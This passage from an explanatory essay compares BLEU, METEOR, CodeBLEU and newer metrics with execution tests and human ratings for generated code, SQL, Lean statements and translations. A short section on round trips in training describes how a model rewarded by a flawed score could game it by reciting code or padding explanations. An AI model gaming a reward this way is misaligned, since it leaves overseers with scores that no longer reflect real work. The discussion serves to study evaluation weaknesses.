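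A word-based method has done well on the same kind of question. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an earlier grader by Fowler and colleagues that uses only the words in an answer, not their order. It performed about as well as typical human graders, though its feedback was limited to right or wrong. Unlike BLEU, it was trained on real student answers. Counting words can therefore work when there are suitable examples to train on, but a new function in a code base has none.

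*ReDefining Code Comprehension* considers asking students to name the function instead of describing it. A name is too short for a line-by-line account, so the student has to identify the function's purpose. Naming is also easier for students who find it hard to express themselves in English. This makes a test out of the leak in HumanEvalExplain, where the name `has_close_elements` reveals the answer because it is a good, very short explanation.

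### Round trips in training

All these weaknesses matter more when a model trains on the score, because the model learns to exploit whatever the score fails to penalize. A model rewarded for each successful round trip could learn to recite the code, as Allamanis and colleagues warned, or to narrate it in as much detail as the length limit allows.

One cautious use of round trips is to filter training data instead of rewarding a model directly. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) trains a model to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. It uses DeepSeek-V3 to write instructions for code from GitHub, some of which might not fit the code. The paper uses round trips to justify keeping only reliable pairs, and a strict selection left 3,100 examples for the final stage of training. To support this, it proves that, under an assumption about how descriptions and code correspond, if the rebuilt code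 is certain to be equivalent to the original, then the description is certain to be equivalent to both.

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. The proof holds only if everything the generator knows about the original code comes from the description. If the generator can also use a revealing function name or a memorized solution, even a wrong description can lead back to the right code. The theorem also requires certainty, which a finite set of tests can't provide.

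For reward-based training of models that write code, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the main reward on running the program and making rewards for other qualities depend on the program working. The same rule could apply to explanations, so that a model would be rewarded for abstraction or readability only if a separate generator rebuilt the function from its text. Explanation B would get no reward, however fluent it was, and a plain account of the mangoes would get a higher reward than a correct list of steps.

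## Where else do overlap scores and working results disagree?

Programs are easier to check than explanations because running a program shows whether it works. Researchers have therefore studied disagreements between text metrics and working results more closely for generated code, where the metric compares a generated program with a reference program.

### Generated programs

Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores with unit-test results when they introduced HumanEval. Their 12-billion-parameter Codex model wrote many programs for each problem, and they ran the unit tests on every program and computed its BLEU score against the reference solution. The scores of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. In their plots for four randomly chosen problems, BLEU does not cleanly separate correct programs from incorrect ones on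 any problem. They did not calculate a correlation, so the result doesn't show how much information BLEU still carries about correctness.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) scored several models by text overlap and by running their code against tests in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*. Their benchmark, ODEX, has 945 Stack Overflow coding questions in four human languages, with hand-written tests. The table gives the results for the 439 English questions. Three of the models are versions of Codex, and CodeGen is a much smaller model.

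| Model | pass@1 | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cushman-001 | 31.91 | 31.27 | 55.43 |
| Codex davinci-001 | 33.62 | 30.94 | 56.01 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.49 | 12.41 | 54.03 |
| Codex davinci-002 | 47.15 | 38.75 | 55.39 |

CodeGen solves about as many problems as the two weaker Codex models, but its BLEU score is less than half of theirs, probably because the models write code differently. Across the three Codex models, METEOR barely changes while pass@1 rises by 15 points, and the best model has the lowest METEOR score. Across the four languages, METEOR identifies the best Codex model only in Russian, while BLEU does so in every language except Spanish.

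Wang and colleagues also found almost no difference in BLEU scores between the strongest model's passing and failing programs. When the task was to double every value in a dictionary, the model wrote a correct two-line loop, but its BLEU score was only 4.8 out of 100 because the reference used a single call. When the task was to find every match for a pattern in a string, the model used `re.match` instead of `re.findall`, and the wrong program still scored 92.5. A third program failed its test because it dropped a space from a password-like string, but BLEU's word splitting ignores spaces, so it scored 100.

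Wang and colleagues see some use in such scores, since a failing program with a high BLEU score probably needs only a small fix. Execution tests can also pass code that doesn't help the user. When asked to decode a particular string, the model wrote only the decoded result, "JKL", and passed, though this wouldn't have shown a user how to decode such strings.

### What programmers think of generated code

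A program that fails its tests can still save a programmer time, so a metric might predict usefulness even if it doesn't predict correctness. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) tested this by having 16 developers rate short Python answers to 472 Stack Overflow questions from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). The table shows the ratings, rescaled to 0–100. TranX is a code generator that predates large language models.

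| Model | Human rating | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 59.85 | 33.04 | 50.66 |
| TranX, extra training and reranking | 40.10 | 33.14 | 48.32 |
| TranX, extra training | 35.22 | 31.48 | 46.55 |
| TranX | 26.69 | 28.58 | 44.03 |
| Baseline | 8.74 | 12.37 | 28.43 |

METEOR ranks all five models correctly. BLEU gives the same score to Codex and the best version of TranX, although the developers rated Codex almost 20 points higher.

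Five models make only ten pairs, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones from the other models. They then checked how often each metric agreed with the developers on which of two models was better. When BLEU put one model significantly ahead by 5 to 10 points, it disagreed with the developers on 12% of pairs, and METEOR disagreed on 9.3%. At gaps of 2 to 5 points, both disagreed on about 15%. They therefore advise against trusting any of the metrics on this dataset when the gap is below five points. For code summaries, METEOR was reliable even at gaps of 2 to 5 points.

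They still expect people to keep using text metrics alongside tests, because someone has to write the tests for every new language and domain, and tests can't rank two weak models if neither passes any.

### Code migration

Text metrics have a better chance of working when a program is translated from one language to another, since the original code fixes most of the structure. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran et al. (2019) studied three systems that translated Java methods into C#. The references were 34,209 methods that programmers had already translated by hand. For each system, a developer with more than eight years of experience rated 375 translations from 0 to 4, mainly on whether they did the same thing as the reference.

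BLEU's correlation with the ratings was moderate, at 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66 for the three systems. Tran and colleagues found translations that BLEU scored too high and others that it scored too low. One translation split a constructor call and put a brace in the middle of it, so the code could not compile, but it scored 0.67. Another worked perfectly but scored 0.40, partly because it used a different kind of loop from the reference.

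Tran and colleagues also deliberately rearranged the output of one of their systems without changing its BLEU score. This is possible because BLEU checks the order of words within short runs but not the order of the runs themselves. If the reference is A B C D, the outputs A B E C D and C D E A B get the same score. If A B opens a file, E reads it and C D closes it, the second output closes the file before opening it. After the rearrangement, the average rating fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. No real system shuffles its output like this, so the experiment shows that BLEU can miss such faults but not that they are common.

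Their alternative, RUBY, compares graphs of how data and control flow through the two programs. If it can't build those graphs, it compares syntax trees, and failing that, the text. Its correlation with the ratings was between 0.75 and 0.82. But a single line of code has little structure to compare, and on the short answers that Evtikhiev and colleagues studied, RUBY disagreed with the developers on 19% of pairs of models, compared with 18% for BLEU.

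### How BLEU reached 0.97

The most favorable figures for BLEU come from a paper that set out to replace it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_weight counts matching words but gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other words. Match_ast is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that the generated program also contains. Match_df does the same for data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. Each part has a weight of 0.25 by default. In one of the paper's examples, a function returns `x` instead of `y` but still has a BLEU score of 95.47 and a perfect syntax match, which shows why the metric also includes data flow.

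Ten people rated the output of several systems on three tasks, using a scale from 1 to 5. For each metric, the table gives the Pearson correlation between the systems' average scores on that metric and their average human ratings.

| Task | Systems | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java methods from documentation | 4 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Translating Java to C# | 4 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Fixing bugs in Java | 3 | 0.923 | 0.979 |

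These figures are compatible with the studies above because they measure how well BLEU ranks whole systems, and averaging hides its errors on single outputs. Suppose the quality of a system's outputs has a standard deviation of 1 and BLEU adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. For single outputs, the correlation between BLEU and quality is then 1/√(1 + 4), or 0.45, and BLEU puts about 35% of pairs in the wrong order. If we average 500 outputs per system and the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation across systems is 0.5/√(0.25 + 5/500), or 0.98.

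As with code explanations, averaging can't remove a bias against one model's style, and when only a few systems are compared, the correlation coefficient may be high despite that bias. In the table of Python answers above, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 0.85, even though the BLEU scores show none of Codex's lead.

With only three systems, a correlation of 0.923 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight if the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed. CodeBLEU's advantage in bug fixing is also doubtful, because BLEU's correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.98, the same as CodeBLEU's, rather than 0.923.

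A high correlation also doesn't make the scores meaningful in themselves. In the bug-fixing task, the three systems scored 90 to 93 on BLEU, but people rated them between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A function with a small bug is already almost identical to its repaired version, so a system that changes almost nothing would score about as well.

### Surface bias in newer code metrics

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) counted 93 papers that had used CodeBLEU since 2021, and tested it alongside three newer metrics. CrystalBLEU ignores runs of words that occur in nearly all code, such as common syntax. CodeBERTScore compares numerical representations of two programs, and CodeScore is a model trained to predict from the text how similarly two programs behave.

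Dristi and Dwyer first took 1,000 pairs of programs in which one was a faster version of the other. Both programs in a pair do the same thing, so an ideal metric would give every pair the same score. Instead, pairs that looked more alike tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between score and surface similarity of 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. They call this surface bias.

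Then they compared three kinds of pairs. The table gives the average score for each.

| Metric | Same behavior, different code | Solutions to different problems | Almost the same code, different behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four metrics score equivalent programs above solutions to different problems. But they give their highest scores to programs broken by a small edit, even though these programs gave a different output from the original on each of 1,000 inputs. In one example, a function checks whether a word reads the same backwards. Changing `!=` to `==` makes its answers wrong but leaves the code 99% similar to the original. A one-line rewrite that compares the word with its reverse is only 48% similar, though it behaves identically.

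Dristi and Dwyer collected 3,117 such difficult pairs in a benchmark called LoCaL, short for "Looks Can Lie". On ordinary pairs, CodeScore's predictions of functional similarity were off by 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On LoCaL they were off by 0.75, and CodeBLEU's error rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

These errors are larger than a researcher would see in everyday use, because Dristi and Dwyer chose the pairs to be hard. When models write wrong code, it usually isn't the reference with one symbol changed. The overlapping BLEU scores that Chen and colleagues found are probably closer to the normal case.

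When Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore on LoCaL pairs, its error on unseen LoCaL pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07, while its error on ordinary pairs rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. However, the model may have simply reversed its old bias toward programs that look alike. In LoCaL, nearly identical programs usually behave differently and programs that look different usually behave alike, so a model could do well by giving similar-looking programs low scores and different-looking programs high ones. Ruling this out would require testing on nearly identical programs that also behave identically.

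Language models acting as judges have a similar weakness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports tests of four judge models with six kinds of superficial change to the code, and none of the models was immune. Some changes made the judges more likely to accept code, whether or not it was correct, and others made them more likely to reject it.

### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database, and researchers have long trained models to turn questions in English into SQL. Queries are short, so a single wrong symbol matters a great deal. Suppose the reference for "Who earns more than 50,000?" is

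`SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary > 50000`

If a model writes `<` instead of `>`, the query returns the wrong people but still gets a BLEU score of 0.71. The condition `50000 < salary` is correct because it is equivalent to `salary > 50000`, but it scores only 0.56 because the words are in a different order.

A researcher can run both queries on the same database and check whether they return the same rows, instead of comparing the queries themselves. Wang and colleagues note that SQL researchers have long scored queries by execution, and cite work from 2017, four years before HumanEval. Execution on one database can miss errors, just as a small set of unit tests can. If nobody in the table earns exactly 50,000, a query with `>=` returns the same rows as the reference and passes.

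### Mathematics in a formal language

Mathematicians use the language Lean to write statements and proofs that software can check step by step. Someone first has to translate each statement from mathematical English, and researchers increasingly use language models for this translation, called autoformalization. According to *ProofBridge* (2025), the field's standard measure is whether Lean accepts the output as well formed. But a well-formed statement can make the wrong claim, and Lean will check a proof of that claim just as strictly.

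Text overlap does not solve this problem. Take the statement that there is no largest number:

`∀ x, ∃ y, x < y`

The statement `∀ x, ∃ y, x < y` means "for every x there is a y with x less than y". Swapping its first two parts gives `∃ y, ∀ x, x < y`, which means that one number is larger than all numbers, including itself. This is false, but its BLEU score against the original is 0.54 if each symbol counts as a word. The statement `∀ a, ∃ b, a < b` only renames the variables, so it means the same as the original, but its BLEU score is 0.

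*Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) compares automatic scores with human experts' verdicts on two sets of mathematical statements. To get a verdict from BLEU, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which a translation counts as correct. BLEU's agreement with the experts peaked within a narrow range of thresholds and dropped sharply outside it. The paper's own metric, which compares the two statements as trees, was less sensitive to the threshold and matched the experts on about 70% of statements. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 on one set and 0.40 on the other, so comparing structure alone also gives many wrong verdicts. BLEU remains in use as a baseline, for example in *FormalRx* (2026).

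Software can also compare formal statements by proof, which it can't do with ordinary text. If a trusted Lean translation exists, the software can try to prove the model's statement from the reference and the reference from the model's statement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports a strong correlation between this kind of check and human evaluation. Its scripts can reject a correct translation when they fail to find a proof that exists. *ProofBridge* also requires the two statements to imply each other, but it uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check this.

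Logical equivalence can also be too loose a test. Any two true theorems imply each other, because each is provable without the other. "There is no largest number" is therefore equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4", and a model that wrote the second in place of the first could pass a sufficiently powerful equivalence check. To avoid this, *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) allows rewording within each part of a statement if a proof justifies the change, but requires the parts to keep their roles in the statement.

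When there is no trusted translation, researchers can make a round trip. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a method in which a translator who has never seen the textbook turns the Lean statement back into English. A language model then judges whether the new English statement implies the original, and whether the original implies it. The first check matters more, because a Lean statement that is stronger than the textbook's is still acceptable. Round-trip evaluation of code explanations runs in the opposite direction, from code to English and back, and ends with a test instead of a judgment about two English texts.

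### Machine translation

BLEU was designed for translation between human languages. According to Evtikhiev and colleagues, Reiter found in a 2018 review that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgment in other kinds of text generation, and he recommended it only for evaluating translation systems.

Researchers have long criticized BLEU even for translation. Tran and colleagues took their shuffling experiment from a 2006 paper by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, who argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe an annual contest among translation metrics, in which the one that agrees best with human judges wins.

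No unit test can check a translated sentence, so human judgment remains the standard. People who don't know French can test a system by having it translate a sentence into French and back, but this round trip can reward bad translations. A system might translate "It rained cats and dogs" word for word as "Il a plu des chats et des chiens", which is not how French speakers describe heavy rain. Translating that word for word back into English restores the original exactly, so the round trip gets a perfect score.

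A good translation can fail the same test. The French idiom "Il pleuvait des cordes" might come back as "It was pouring", which means the same as the original sentence but shares only the word "it". Comparing the two sentences by word overlap brings back the problem that the round trip was supposed to avoid. In HumanEvalExplain, the round trip ends with a program, and unit tests check it regardless of its wording.

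### One right answer or many

Much of the difference between these tasks comes from how many correct answers each one allows. Ren and colleagues scored systems by the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference. For bug fixing, this score had a correlation of 0.999 with human ratings, higher than BLEU or CodeBLEU. Only three systems were compared, but Ren and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a small bug usually has only one natural fix. For writing Java methods from documentation, where many different methods are correct, exact matching had the lowest correlation of the three metrics, at 0.912.

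The other factor is how much a small change matters. Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that swapping two groups of words in a sentence often leaves its meaning almost intact, while the same swap in a program often makes it invalid. Overlap scores fail most on programs, queries and formal statements, which have many right answers, as translations do, but which almost any small change can make wrong. Code explanations are ordinary prose, but a generator or a reader has to recover exact behavior from them, so a single "not" or "further" can do as much damage as a wrong symbol in the code.
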